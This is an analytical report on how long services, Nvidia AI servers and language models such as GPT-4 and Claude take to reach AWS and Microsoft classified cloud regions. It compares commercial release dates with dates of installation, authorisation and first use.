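# How far classified cloud regions lag behind commercial clouds in services, AI chips and models

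## What isolated government cloud regions are and how their lag is measured

Classified cloud regions are groups of data centres in which a commercial provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft, runs its cloud for government customers on networks cut off from the internet. Intelligence agencies and armed forces keep Secret and Top Secret data there and rent computing power as they need it. Ordinary software services, artificial intelligence (AI) chips and language models reach these regions later than they reach the public cloud. The delay is also relevant outside government, because an AI developer that trained its models on a network without internet access to protect them from theft would face some of the same delays.

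### Regions, partitions and classification levels

A cloud region is a location where a customer can choose to run a program. According to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021), Microsoft defines a region as a set of data centres joined by a dedicated network and close enough together to communicate quickly. AWS builds each region from several Availability Zones, which are clusters of data centres with separate power and networking, so that a failure in one zone leaves the others running. Each region has its own list of services and stock of machines. A provider can sell a new database in Virginia months before selling it in Frankfurt, so commercial regions also lag behind one another.

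AWS also groups its regions into partitions. According to AWS's *Partitions*, each region belongs to exactly one partition, and neither login credentials nor functions that copy data between regions work across partitions. The ordinary commercial regions form one partition, the Chinese regions another, and a set of American government regions called GovCloud a third. The classified regions have their own partitions.

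The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets American classification levels by the harm that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The Pentagon uses a second scale for cloud services, with four Impact Levels defined by its network agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). The Pentagon office that wants to put a system in the cloud determines which level fits its data. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) gives the current definitions. Impact Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity data. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which agencies must protect by law or policy. Level 5 adds unclassified national security systems, and Impact Level 6 (IL6),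 the highest, covers classified data up to Secret. Above Secret, the intelligence agencies run their own approved cloud services, and providers seek accreditation under a separate rule, Intelligence Community Directive 503.

### Who can reach which region

AWS describes GovCloud as isolated, meaning that it is separate from other AWS regions. It has its own hardware and accounts, and only vetted US citizens administer it. Its network addresses can still be reached from the public internet, though only GovCloud customers can use them. AWS checks that each customer is an American entity, which may be a contractor or university as well as a government body. The region takes unclassified data up to Impact Level 5. It is a useful contrast when studying lag because it combines government vetting with an ordinary internet connection.

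An isolated region has no connection to the internet or to the provider's commercial network. Among American regions, only the Secret and Top Secret ones are isolated in this sense. At the Secret level, DISA requires a "closed self-contained environment" on infrastructure shared with no customers outside government. Users connect through the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet), the military's Secret-level network, or through other approved circuits. SIPRNet uses the same technology as the internet but has no public access. A Secret region is therefore closed to the public but still linked to a large network with many users, so it is less isolated than a single sealed building.

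Access also depends on contracts. When AWS announced its first Secret region in 2017, the intelligence agencies could use it immediately through a contract they already held, while other parts of government needed their own contract and access to a Secret-level network. AWS now lists defence contractors and federal civilian agencies among the users of its Secret cloud, and it has opened a version for cleared companies. Its Top Secret cloud primarily serves the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense, along with partners in civilian agencies, research centres and private industry. AWS claims that this cloud has "complete physical and network isolation" and round-the-clock support from cleared US citizens.

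A provider may offer an IL6 cloud only under contract to a government department, so the service is not commercially available in the usual sense. But according to its guide, DISA expects the infrastructure to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial offering. The same product should therefore appear in both places, so lag can be measured by comparing release dates. A custom system built for classified work would have no commercial date to compare with.

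### A short chronology

AWS opened GovCloud in 2011. According to AWS, its Top Secret-East region, launched in 2014, was the first air-gapped commercial cloud (one with no network link to the internet) accredited for classified work. The AWS Secret region followed in 2017. Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Government Secret, gained IL6 authorisation in early 2020, and Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6, ICD 503* (2020) reported that it had three regions and more than 35 services. In 2021, Microsoft opened Azure Government Top Secret in August, and AWS opened Top Secret-West, more than 1,000 miles from Top Secret-East. AWS (2025) announced a second Secret region, Secret-West, on 22 October 2025.

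Lag can be measured only from 2014, when the first isolated commercial cloud opened, and for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud only from 2021. Each provider now has several isolated regions at the same classification level, so a product can reach Top Secret-East well before Top Secret-West. A notice that a service is "available in the Top Secret cloud" may be true of only one region.

### Four dates that reports confuse

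Software moves from a less classified network, which engineers call the low side, to a classified network, which they call the high side. A product that makes this move has four milestone dates.

- Commercial general availability is the date on which the provider opens the product to ordinary customers, usually after a preview for a selected few.
- Installation is the date on which the product first runs on the high side.
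- Authorisation is the date on which an official decides that the system may handle data at the given classification level.
- First real use is the date on which somebody does actual classified work with it.

Azure Government Top Secret shows how far apart a cloud's buildout and its authorisation to operate can be. Route Fifty's *Microsoft introduces Top Secret cloud* (2020) reports that Microsoft announced the cloud on 7 December 2020. Microsoft's own post that day said it had "recently completed the buildout" and that accreditation was still in progress. Route Fifty's *Microsoft unwraps top secret cloud* (2021) reports that Microsoft announced its authorisation to operate on 16 August 2021, a little over eight months later. The true interval could be longer, since the buildout finished some time before December, or shorter, since the authorisation may have come before Microsoft announced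 it. Microsoft called the August event "general availability", a phrase providers also use for commercial launches, but August 2021 is not a commercial launch date.

In 2017, by contrast, AWS announced the "launch" of its Secret region before the region had been assessed and accredited. The other company announced general availability after accreditation, so the two announcement dates mark different events.

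In May 2024 Microsoft installed GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, in its Top Secret cloud. Nextgov's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024) reported this as the model's "availability", while DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) called it a deployment and added that Pentagon officials could use the model once it was accredited. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, would not predict when that would happen, because the government controls the process. Of the four dates, May 2024 was an installation date.

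Authorisation can refer to either of two decisions. For commercial services, the Pentagon first decides whether a service is secure enough in general, and then the office that wants to use it accepts the risk for its own system. Providers tend to publicise the general decision, but the office's decision is seldom public.

### Lag as a difference between two named dates

Lag is the time from general availability in a commercial region to availability in an isolated region. Since "availability" can refer to installation, authorisation or use, a lag figure means little unless its author gives both dates. The invented case below shows how much the choice of date affects the figure. A provider begins selling a new type of AI server to commercial customers on 1 January 2025, then brings the same server to a Secret region.

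| Event | Date | Lag since commercial general availability |
|---|---|---|
| Provider opens the server type to commercial customers | 1 January 2025 | – |
| Engineers install it in the Secret region | 1 September 2025 | 8 months |
| An official authorises it for Secret data | 1 December 2025 | 11 months |
| An agency runs its first classified job on it | 1 February 2026 | 13 months |

All three figures are correct. The provider's press office would probably quote 8 months, a security official 11, and the analyst who had been waiting for the machine 13. Installing the server took 8 of the 13 months, the review took 3, and the customer's own preparations took 2. Halving the review would save six weeks, a useful but small part of the total. A reader who saw only the 13-month figure might blame the review for the whole delay.

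The measured lag also depends on the starting date. If the provider had unveiled the server at a trade show on 1 October 2024, three months before selling it, counting from that day would lengthen the wait until first use from 13 months to 16. If a commercial region in Europe had received the server on 1 April 2025, counting from then would shorten the wait to 10 months, even though nothing about the Secret region had changed. The sensible starting point is the date when the first commercial region offered the product, because a customer with no need for isolation could have bought it then.

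### What a figure for lag leaves out

Lag can be measured only for products that have reached an isolated region. Products that never arrived show up instead in the catalogue gap, which is the set of commercial services that an isolated region does not offer on a given date. By Microsoft's own counts, Azure Government Top Secret opened in August 2021 with a little over 60 services, when Azure Government Secret had 73. Eight months earlier, Azure Government, the company's internet-connected counterpart to GovCloud, already had 137 services cleared at the highest civilian security baseline. These three numbers do not come from a single list, and providers differ in what they count as one service, so they are a rough guide at best.

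The catalogue gap, meaning the number of services missing from an isolated region, depends on both the lag and the share of services that never arrive. If a provider releases 24 services a year and each reaches the isolated region after exactly 12 months, the region will always be missing 24. With an 8-month lag, it will be missing 16. If the lag is 12 months but a quarter of the releases never arrive, 18 a year arrive late and the other 6 add to the gap every year for as long as the provider keeps them on sale. The average lag calculated from release notices alone would still be 12 months, even as the gap grew.

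The capacity gap is the difference in the number of chips on offer. A provider can truthfully announce a new accelerator, a chip built for AI computation, when the isolated region has only one rack of them running. One rack may be plenty for an agency that wants to search documents with a language model. Frontier training, which means training models at or near the largest scale of the time, needs very large numbers of chips working together, so the first rack's arrival is little evidence that a region can support it. AWS tells customers of both its classified clouds that cloud computing lets them start hundreds or thousands of servers in minutes, but it gives no count of accelerators with that claim. A region could receive every new chip only a few months late and still lack enough of them for a large training run.

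### Why the public evidence is thin

How much a provider publishes varies with the classification level. For its Secret cloud, AWS keeps a public list of services authorised at IL6 and a page of dated notices, but its page on the Top Secret cloud has no such list. Microsoft lists the Azure services within the scope of its IL6 authorisation, but *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* refers customers to their account representative to find out which services are available, and to DISA for the authorisation letter.

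Outsiders cannot easily check either. Prowler's open-source tool for auditing cloud accounts has no built-in way to scan AWS's isolated partitions. Secrecy law may explain some of the gaps in public information. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials may classify information about the capabilities of systems and installations that bear on national security. They may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that they do not reveal individually. A complete, dated list of the chips in a Top Secret region could plausibly qualify, since it would hint at the agencies' capabilities. It is not public whether any official has classified a catalogue on that ground, and commercial discretion could explain some of the gaps just as well.

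Public notices are a biased sample. Providers announce services when they arrive but have little reason to publicise long delays, so averages based on these notices probably understate the typical lag. For an individual product, a notice can instead overstate the lag, because the provider may wait for permission or a conference before announcing something customers have used for weeks. A dated notice is good evidence that a product had reached the stage it describes by that date, but much weaker evidence of when it reached that stage.

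These regions are relevant to an AI developer because the same companies run the same products on both sides of the gap. A developer might want to train in isolation to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to run a copy. Unlike an agency, a private company working on its own data would not need a government official to authorise each service. Of the three figures in the invented case, the 8 months to installation is therefore closest to its situation, and 13 months would overstate its lag. It might do better than 8 months if it ordered chips directly for its isolated site instead of waiting for a provider to supply a small government market. The capacity gap would trouble it far more than it troubles most agencies, but there is less public information about that gap than about the other measures.

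## Release records for services and processors

AWS publishes a dated notice when it first offers a new type of server, and it has published similar notices when several types reached its Secret region. The gaps between these dates are the best public measurements of lag. Customers of Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), the company's computing service, rent servers by type, and each type has a short name that indicates its purpose and generation. Types whose names begin with P or G contain Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the accelerators on which most AI models run. Those beginning with M, C, R or I rely on ordinary processors and differ mainly in how much memory or storage they have. The dates can be compared directly because a type keeps its name and nearly the same specifications in every region.

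The P5, which contains Nvidia's H100 chip, is the most useful case because AWS sells it for training large language models. AWS opened it to commercial customers in Northern Virginia and Oregon on 26 July 2023 (AWS, 2023) and announced it for the Secret region on 15 August 2024 (AWS, 2024), a lag of 386 days, or a little under 13 months.

The G6 uses Nvidia's L4, a smaller chip better suited to graphics and running trained models than to training large ones. AWS began selling the G6 commercially on 4 April 2024, according to *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6 instances* (2024). It announced the G6 for the Secret region 328 days later, on 26 February 2025 (AWS, 2025).

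The same method works for ordinary processors. AWS's *Introducing Amazon EC2 I4i instances* (2022) and *Introducing Amazon EC2 M6id instances* (2022) give the commercial release dates of two instance types with Intel's third-generation Xeon processor. AWS's *Introducing Amazon EC2 C7i instances* (2023), *Introducing Amazon EC2 R7i instances* (2023) and launch notice for the M7i and M7i-flex (2023) give the dates for four types with the fourth generation, of which the M7i-flex is a variant of the M7i for lighter workloads. AWS announced all six types for the Secret region between July 2024 and September 2025.

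| Machine | Processor or accelerator | First commercial sale | Secret region notice | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G6 | Nvidia L4 | 4 April 2024 | 26 February 2025 | 328 |
| P5 | Nvidia H100 | 26 July 2023 | 15 August 2024 | 386 |
| R7i | Intel Xeon, fourth generation | 16 October 2023 | 8 April 2025 | 540 |
| C7i | Intel Xeon, fourth generation | 14 September 2023 | 30 July 2025 | 685 |
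| M7i | Intel Xeon, fourth generation | 2 August 2023 | 26 June 2025 | 694 |
| M7i-flex | Intel Xeon, fourth generation | 2 August 2023 | 27 September 2025 | 787 |
| I4i | Intel Xeon, third generation | 27 April 2022 | 25 July 2024 | 820 |
| M6id | Intel Xeon, third generation | 26 May 2022 | 19 June 2025 | 1,120 |

Two of the Secret dates are uncertain. AWS dated its M6id notice 19 June 2025 (AWS, 2025) and its M7i notice 26 June (AWS, 2025), but the web addresses of both contain the month of August. Using August dates would lengthen those lags by roughly five to ten weeks without changing the overall pattern. The notices contain other errors. For example, AWS (2024) announced eight I4i sizes for the Secret region but listed ten.

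AWS opened its second Secret region, Secret-West, on 22 October 2025. Every Secret notice in the table is from before that date, so all of them describe Secret-East. AWS named no machine types at the opening, and it is not public whether customers in Secret-West can rent an H100.

### Whether AI chips arrive sooner than ordinary processors

The two GPU machines have the shortest lags in the table. The P5's lag was 386 days, and the shortest among the ordinary machines was 540, for the R7i. The six ordinary machines average 774 days, a little over two years.

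The P5 and the M7i make the best comparison because AWS released them a week apart in the summer of 2023. The P5 reached the Secret region more than ten months before the M7i. The G6 also reached it before the R7i, C7i and M7i, although AWS launched the G6 roughly six to eight months after them.

Comparing machines of the same age matters because the table lists only machines that have arrived, which makes lags look shorter for recent products. The last Secret notice in the table dates from September 2025, so the G6, launched in April 2024, could have shown a lag of at most 18 months. If it had needed three years, as the M6id did, it would still be missing from the table. The P5 and the M7i had almost exactly the same time to arrive, so this bias cannot explain the difference between them.

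The G5, an older GPU machine with Nvidia's A10G chip, weakens the pattern. AWS (2023) announced it for the Secret region on 5 October 2023, nearly two years after its commercial release in late 2021. That lag is about as long as the M7i's. AWS then delivered the P5 and the G6 in roughly half that time. Three machines are too few to establish a trend, but the improvement coincides with a surge of interest in language models. Demand from agencies is a plausible reason for it, though AWS does not publish the reasons for its order of delivery.

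That order depends on more than the chip. The R7i, C7i, M7i and M7i-flex all use the same custom Intel processor, and AWS launched them within 75 days of one another, but their arrivals in the Secret region were spread over almost six months. The R7i went on sale last but reached the Secret region first. AWS announced it there in April (AWS, 2025), then added the C7i at the end of July (AWS, 2025) and the M7i-flex in late September (AWS, *Amazon EC2 C7i-flex and M7i-flex instances are now available*, 2025).

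The M6id is a more extreme case. It uses the same generation of Intel processor as the I4i, which AWS had announced for the Secret region nearly 11 months earlier, so its 1,120-day lag cannot be the time AWS needs to bring that processor into a classified building. The M6id also arrived only a week before the M7i, a general-purpose machine one generation newer. AWS was probably filling a low-priority gap in an older product range. Long lags like this reflect priority at least as much as difficulty, so the shortest lags are a better guide than the average to how fast AWS can move when customers press for a machine.

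### How many chips stand behind a notice

None of these notices includes the number of machines. AWS reused much of its sales text from the commercial P5 notice in the Secret one. In the commercial notice, from July 2023, AWS said it places P5 machines in UltraClusters, which are large groups of servers with fast links between them, and that these hold up to 20,000 H100 chips. In the Secret notice it repeated the network speed of each machine, up to 3,200 gigabits per second, but left out the passage on UltraClusters.

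AWS may have left out the cluster size because the Secret region had no cluster that large, because the size was sensitive, or simply to shorten the text. A habit of trimming government notices is a little less likely to be the reason, because AWS mentioned scaling to tens of thousands of GPUs when it brought a newer machine to GovCloud in 2026. Even the commercial figure is a limit on cluster design and does not show how many H100s customers could rent on a given day.

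Another hint about scale comes from October 2023, when AWS brought SageMaker, its service for building and training machine-learning models, to the Secret region and said training jobs there "can scale to tens of instances". An instance is one rented machine, and the GPU machines there have at most eight GPUs each, so tens of them would contain a few hundred GPUs. That is enough to adapt an existing model to an agency's documents, but far fewer than 20,000. The region could hold more GPUs than this, because the description covers only SageMaker and predates the H100 notice by ten months, and customers could rent machines without SageMaker.

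The 386 days are the delay before Secret customers could rent at least one H100 machine. The delay before they could rent as many machines as commercial customers may be much longer, and AWS has published nothing from which to calculate it.

### Newer AI chips with no public arrival date

Nvidia has since released the H200, B200 and B300, which AWS rents out in its P5en, P6-B200 and P6-B300 instances. As of early October 2026, AWS does not appear to have announced any of them for its Secret or Top Secret cloud. It is unclear whether Trainium, AWS's own AI chip, is available in either cloud.

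Despite the missing notices, the commercial release dates allow a comparison with the H100. AWS was selling the H200 machine in Northern California by 6 May 2025 (AWS, 2025). The B200 machine went on sale in Northern Virginia on 23 July 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances are now available in US East (N. Virginia)* (2025). By 7 October 2026, customers in those regions had been able to rent the H200 for at least 519 days and the B200 for at least 441. Both periods are longer than the 386 days the H100 took to reach the Secret region.

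The lag for newer chips may have grown, or AWS may have installed some of them without a public notice. AWS may also have skipped the H200 in the Secret region and waited for a later chip, in which case the H200 belongs to the catalogue gap and has no lag. These possibilities have very different implications for anyone who wants to train in isolation, but public records do not show which are correct. The B300 is newer than the H200, so the lack of a notice for it is weaker evidence of delay.

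The table also has no column for Top Secret, because AWS does not seem to publish a comparable series of notices for that cloud. The H100, for example, could have reached Top Secret-East before Secret-East or a year after it.

Microsoft publishes even less about hardware. Unlike AWS, it has no public series of dates showing when machines arrived, or at least none that would support a table. Google and Oracle also sell classified clouds to the American government, and their lags may differ from those of AWS.

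### How far commercial regions lag behind one another

AWS releases new instance types in a few commercial regions first. It launched the P5 in two regions, the G6 in three and the ordinary types in four to six, and other regions followed over weeks, months or more than a year. Any estimate of how much isolation delays classified regions has to allow for this.

AWS made the I4i available in nine more regions, including Northern California and Singapore, 72 days after its launch (AWS, *Amazon EC2 I4i Instances are now available in nine additional regions*, 2022). The M6id reached Tokyo after 105 days (AWS, *Amazon EC2 C6id, M6id and R6id instances are now available*, 2022). The G6 reached Spain after 168 days (AWS, *Amazon EC2 G6 instances now available in Spain region*, 2024) and Zurich, Stockholm, Mumbai, Sydney and São Paulo after 194 days (AWS, *Amazon EC2 G6 instances now available in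 additional regions*, 2024). AWS added another region for the R7i in March 2025, about 17 months after its launch (AWS, 2025).

| Machine | Commercial regions on launch day | Later commercial arrivals, in days after launch | Secret region, in days after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| I4i | 4 | 72 (nine regions) | 820 |
| M6id | 4 | 105 (Tokyo) | 1,120 |
| G6 | 3 | 168 (Spain), 194 (five regions) | 328 |
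| R7i | 6 | about 500 to 530 (one region) | 540 |

The Secret region waited 328 days for the G6, 134 days longer than São Paulo. If São Paulo is the baseline, ordinary rollout accounts for about 60 per cent of that wait, and factors specific to the Secret region account for the rest. The R7i reached the Secret region only one to six weeks after it reached a commercial region that AWS served late. By contrast, the Secret region waited 820 days for the I4i, 748 days longer than nine commercial regions did.

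These baselines are also limited, because a commercial region that never received a machine produces no notice. The later commercial arrivals therefore include only regions that AWS chose to serve. The G6 reached AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separately run cloud for European customers, on 7 May 2026 (AWS, 2026). That was 763 days after the commercial launch and more than 14 months after the G6 reached the Secret region. But the European cloud is much newer than the G6, so most of that interval reflects when AWS built the cloud.

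Subtracting a regional baseline helps show how much longer AWS takes to serve an isolated region than a distant commercial one. But a developer that moved its training into isolation would still face the full 328-day delay, because a company in São Paulo could rent a G6 in Virginia over the internet from the first day.

### GovCloud as a comparison

GovCloud, which is vetted for government use but connected to the internet, has received the newest AI machines surprisingly early. When AWS (2026) announced the B200 machine for GovCloud (US-West) on 6 May 2026, only three commercial regions had it (Oregon, Northern Virginia and Ohio). The B200 reached Mumbai on 16 June (AWS, *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances are now available in the Asia Pacific (Mumbai)*, 2026). AWS's notices for other machines name at least 20 commercial regions, so GovCloud got the machine before the great majority of them.

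The B300 machine reached GovCloud with even less delay. A blog that reposts AWS announcements carried *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the AWS GovCloud (US-East)* (2026) in April 2026. Northern Virginia, one of the two regions where AWS had launched the H100, got the machine only on 6 May, according to *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the US East* (2026). A repost is weaker evidence than the original, but this one fits AWS's own region list. In August, *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the Asia Pacific (Seoul)* (2026) listed the regions as Oregon, GovCloud (US-East), Northern Virginia and Seoul, apparently in order of arrival. Hyderabad and São Paulo followed on 28 August, according to AWS (2026). GovCloud was therefore probably the second region anywhere to offer the B300.

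GovCloud looks slower when the lag is counted in days. It got the B200 at least 287 days after commercial customers in Northern Virginia could rent one, close to the 328 days that the G6 took to reach the Secret region. GovCloud came early in the order because AWS was slow to bring the B200 to any region. The two figures suggest that a wait of nine months or more is normal for scarce AI chips, even in a government region with an internet connection. They do not prove that isolation added only six weeks, because the chips differ and their supply presumably did too.

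For ordinary processors, the gap between the two kinds of government region can be far larger. AWS's *Amazon EC2 C6id, M6id, R6id instances are now available in additional regions* (2023), published in April, lists GovCloud (US-West) among the regions with the M6id. The Secret region got the M6id more than two years later. The Secret notice doesn't mention the C6id and R6id, which AWS had offered alongside the M6id elsewhere. Those two types may never have reached the Secret region, or they may have arrived without an announcement.

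GovCloud has had accelerators for training since at least August 2022, when AWS added the P4d, which uses Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100 (AWS, 2022). Vetting and separate accounts evidently do not stop AWS from placing expensive training hardware in a government region early. A general lack of US government customers for the M6id does not fully explain its delay in the Secret region.

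### Counting services

Service catalogues are harder to date than machines but easier to count. AWS's *DoD CC SRG* list shows which services hold Pentagon authorisation, with one column for the commercial regions in the eastern and western United States, three for GovCloud and one for the Secret region at IL6.

All ten services in the first ten rows have a tick for the commercial regions at Impact Level 2, seven for GovCloud at the same level, six for GovCloud at Impact Level 5, and five for the Secret region (Impact Level 6). The services with a tick in every column are basic tools for databases, data queries and program interfaces, along with Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models. Those missing at Impact Level 6 include Braket, a quantum computing service, and Bedrock AgentCore, a set of tools for running AI agents that is authorised in GovCloud up to Impact Level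 5. The list is alphabetical, so its first ten rows are not a random sample, and the share of them with a tick for the Secret region is a poor estimate of the share for the whole list.

A blank at IL6 also does not prove that a service is absent. AWS may have installed it while the review continues, or it may have decided that no Secret customer wants it. The commercial column is incomplete too, because it lists only services that have passed a Pentagon review at Impact Level 2. It omits any service that AWS sells to ordinary companies but has never submitted for review, so the list probably understates the gap between the full commercial catalogue and the Secret one. The list also does not show which accelerators a region has, because its rows are services. EC2 can stay authorised for years while the machines it rents out change.

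The catalogue of AWS's Secret region has grown in batches. In the months after the region opened in November 2017, DISA added 11 services to its authorisation, and AWS told customers to ask their account executive for the full catalogue. DISA later authorised another 15 at once, after an evaluation by members of the intelligence community, according to AWS. Authorisation dates are therefore a poor measure of how long any one service needed, because a service that was ready early may have waited for the others in its batch.

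The dated notices for single services suggest longer lags than those for machines. SageMaker went on sale commercially in late 2017 and reached the Secret region on 19 October 2023, almost six years later. Network Firewall, a managed service that filters a customer's network traffic, went on sale commercially in late 2020, and AWS (2025) announced it for the Secret region on 8 August 2025. Both lags are far longer than the P5's 386 days. Bedrock reached Secret-East on 22 November 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025).

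The notices are not a complete record of releases. The page for January 2023 contains a single item, in which AWS (2023) announced a tool for managing backup copies of disks. The page for January 2024 has two, and neither is a new AWS service in the usual sense. In one, AWS (2024) announced version 3.8.0 of ParallelCluster, a tool for running groups of machines as a single computer. In the other, it announced the Secret region's version of AWS Marketplace, a shop for other companies' software. AWS had set up a marketplace for the intelligence community in 2016, and the Secret region's version began with 30 vendors and 170 products, by AWS's count. Other companies' software has its own gap between the classified and commercial regions, which a list of AWS services does not measure.

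Microsoft's counts are older and less detailed, but they suggest that a region can contain services its IL6 authorisation does not cover. In August 2021, Microsoft counted 73 services in Azure Government Secret. Ten months later, *Azure Government Secret expands DoD IL6 services, receives highest level information categorization* (2022) announced that the region's IL6 authorisation had grown to cover more than 60. If Microsoft counted the same way both times, up to a dozen services were in the region without that authorisation. They may have run under the intelligence community's separate approval, or the gap may reflect a change in what Microsoft counted as one service.

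The selection of services also narrows below the Secret level. In late 2020, Microsoft had 137 Azure Government services cleared at the highest civilian baseline, and about 97 of them, or roughly 70 per cent, had reached Impact Level 5. Microsoft's website now advertises more than 200 commercial Azure products. Dividing the 60-odd services of 2022 by that total would give a share of about 30 per cent, but the dates are four years apart and a product is not the same unit as a service. A current count at IL6 would require tallying Microsoft's list of authorised services, and no such public list exists for Top Secret.

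Oracle claims that its regions have equal catalogues. Checking this for a classified region would require a dated list of the services its customers can use and the commercial list for the same day. Even equal catalogues would not show how many machines each region has or which software versions it runs. Microsoft claims less for its government clouds, warning customers that the extra authorisations in Azure Government may limit the range of services and AI on offer. It suggests that customers who want the newest AI use commercial Azure where possible, which is not an option for agencies' Secret data.

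## Case histories of language models brought into Secret and Top Secret clouds

A trained language model is a file of weights that suitable software can run on suitable accelerators. A provider that already has the software and accelerators in an isolated region should be able to add a new model much faster than a new server. Five dated cases from Microsoft and AWS broadly fit that expectation, although the earliest took more than a year.

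### GPT-4 in Azure Government Top Secret

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced on 7 May 2024 that it had installed the model in its Top Secret cloud. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the service had gone live on 2 May. The lag from release to installation was therefore 415 days, a month longer than the P5 took to reach AWS's Secret region.

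Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, told Manson that the company had worked on the system for 18 months, so the project began around November 2022, about four months before OpenAI released GPT-4. The model was available for most of that time, so the main job must have been preparing a place to run it rather than copying it across. Microsoft overhauled an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa and put the model and its supporting components on a network that only the American government could reach. Chappell said that his team had not been sure in 2022 how to do this, and he described the result as the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet.

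Microsoft has not published how the 18 months divided between the overhaul, the software and the security work. The figure is still one of the few public measurements of how long a capable company took to build such a platform for the first time. Microsoft already had a supercomputer, so it did not have to wait for new chips, but it was building for Top Secret data under government rules that a private company would not face. An AI developer considering isolation could therefore need more or less time, depending on whether it already has the chips.

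The installed model was static. Chappell said it could read an agency's files but would not learn from them, so one user's secrets could not surface in an answer to someone else. He also told DefenseScoop that agencies could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. This is consistent with the model being static, because "static" means only that ordinary use does not change it. A static model also becomes older over time, since it stays at the version engineers brought in until they bring in another.

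By Chappell's estimate, about 10,000 people could in theory use the system once the intelligence community had tested and accredited it.

### GPT-4o and the wait for authorisation

Accreditation came 259 days after GPT-4 went live. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities*, posted on 16 January 2025, announced that 26 more products in the company's Top Secret cloud had been authorised under Intelligence Community Directive 503. One was Azure OpenAI Service, which gives Microsoft's customers access to OpenAI's models. FedScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* reported that the 2024 installation had been for testing and that the new authorisation allowed wider use.

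By then Microsoft was advertising GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released on 13 May 2024, only 11 days after GPT-4 went live in the Top Secret cloud. GPT-4o's authorisation was announced 248 days after its release, a little over eight months. Microsoft did not publish an installation date, so the technical part of that lag could have taken anything from a few weeks to most of the eight months.

An analyst who wanted a model at least as capable as GPT-4 for Top Secret work had to wait 674 days (about 22 months) from GPT-4's release. Installation took 415 of those days, and the authorisation was announced 259 days later. Review probably took up only part of those 259 days. Microsoft announced 26 authorisations on one day, so Azure OpenAI may have been ready earlier and waited for the rest of the batch, as services in AWS's Secret region seem to have done. Microsoft may also still have been finishing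 the service.

Microsoft told Top Secret customers that they could use Azure Machine Learning, another product in the batch, to train and run open-source models and to bring in or build their own large language models. An agency with its own engineers no longer depended on Microsoft to deliver every new model. Microsoft's notices would not list models that agencies brought in themselves, so the public record of model arrivals is incomplete. Microsoft did not say how many accelerators would be available.

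### Amazon Bedrock and the models on it

AWS's case involves two lags, one for the Bedrock service and one for the models on it. The models are separate products with their own release dates, and several come from other companies.

AWS opened Bedrock to commercial customers on 28 September 2023. It opened the service in its Top Secret cloud 473 days later, on 13 January 2025, the date of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025). The main model was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October 2024, so the model lagged by only 83 days.

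The 12-week model lag reflects AWS's choice of a recent model for the launch. It does not measure how fast AWS can update a running service, because the model and the service arrived together. Anthropic had released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and launching with that version on the same day would have produced a model lag of 207 days. The 473-day service lag does not depend on the choice of model, so it is a better measure of how long the work took.

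Top Secret customers also got only part of Bedrock. AWS launched it with two models, the other being Titan Text Embeddings v2, which converts text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. The launch included the console and a safety feature called Guardrails, but AWS left two features for later releases: Knowledge Bases, which lets a model draw on a customer's documents, and Agents, which lets it carry out tasks in several steps. Searching an agency's own reports was one of the main uses AWS advertised, but the built-in tool for it was not yet available. Customers could have built a substitute at their own expense. Classified regions can therefore lag in the features of a single service as well as in the number of services, and this is easy to miss in a release notice.

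Bedrock reached the Secret-East region on 22 November 2025, 786 days after its commercial launch. The leading model was Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, which arrived 54 days after Anthropic released the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025. The same AWS notice covered Nova Lite, a smaller AWS model that commercial customers had been using since December 2024, almost a year earlier. The difference between the two lags is very weak evidence of how hard either model was to install.

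AWS (2025) announced that Sonnet 4.5 was available in GovCloud on 10 November, 42 days after the commercial release and 12 days before the Secret region got the Gov version.

The comparison is a little loose, because Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 is not strictly the same product as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AWS did not explain how they differ. A developer can adapt a model to government work by training it further, changing which requests it refuses, or testing it against requirements that commercial customers do not have. If Anthropic began that work after the September release, the 54 days include it, and the transfer alone took less time. If Anthropic built both versions at the same time, the 54 days are close to the lag of an ordinary model. The Gov version has no commercial release date, so the lag is measured from the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

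### Why Top Secret came before Secret

AWS and Microsoft both brought language models to their Top Secret clouds before their Secret clouds. AWS brought Bedrock to the Top Secret cloud 313 days before Secret-East. Microsoft installed GPT-4 in the Top Secret cloud before the service was approved for unclassified government work. Phillips (2024), the Microsoft executive who announces most of its government releases, reported approval at FedRAMP High, the strictest civilian cloud baseline, only on 12 August 2024.

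Part of the explanation is that the intelligence agencies approve Top Secret services and DISA approves Secret ones, and neither has to wait for the other. Microsoft's dates show that the order matters little once a service is ready. *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) puts the IL6 authorisation in early February 2025, a few weeks after the company announced the Top Secret one. Microsoft announced the February decision about ten weeks later, on 16 April, so the announcement dates alone give a gap of 90 days between the two levels, several times the real one.

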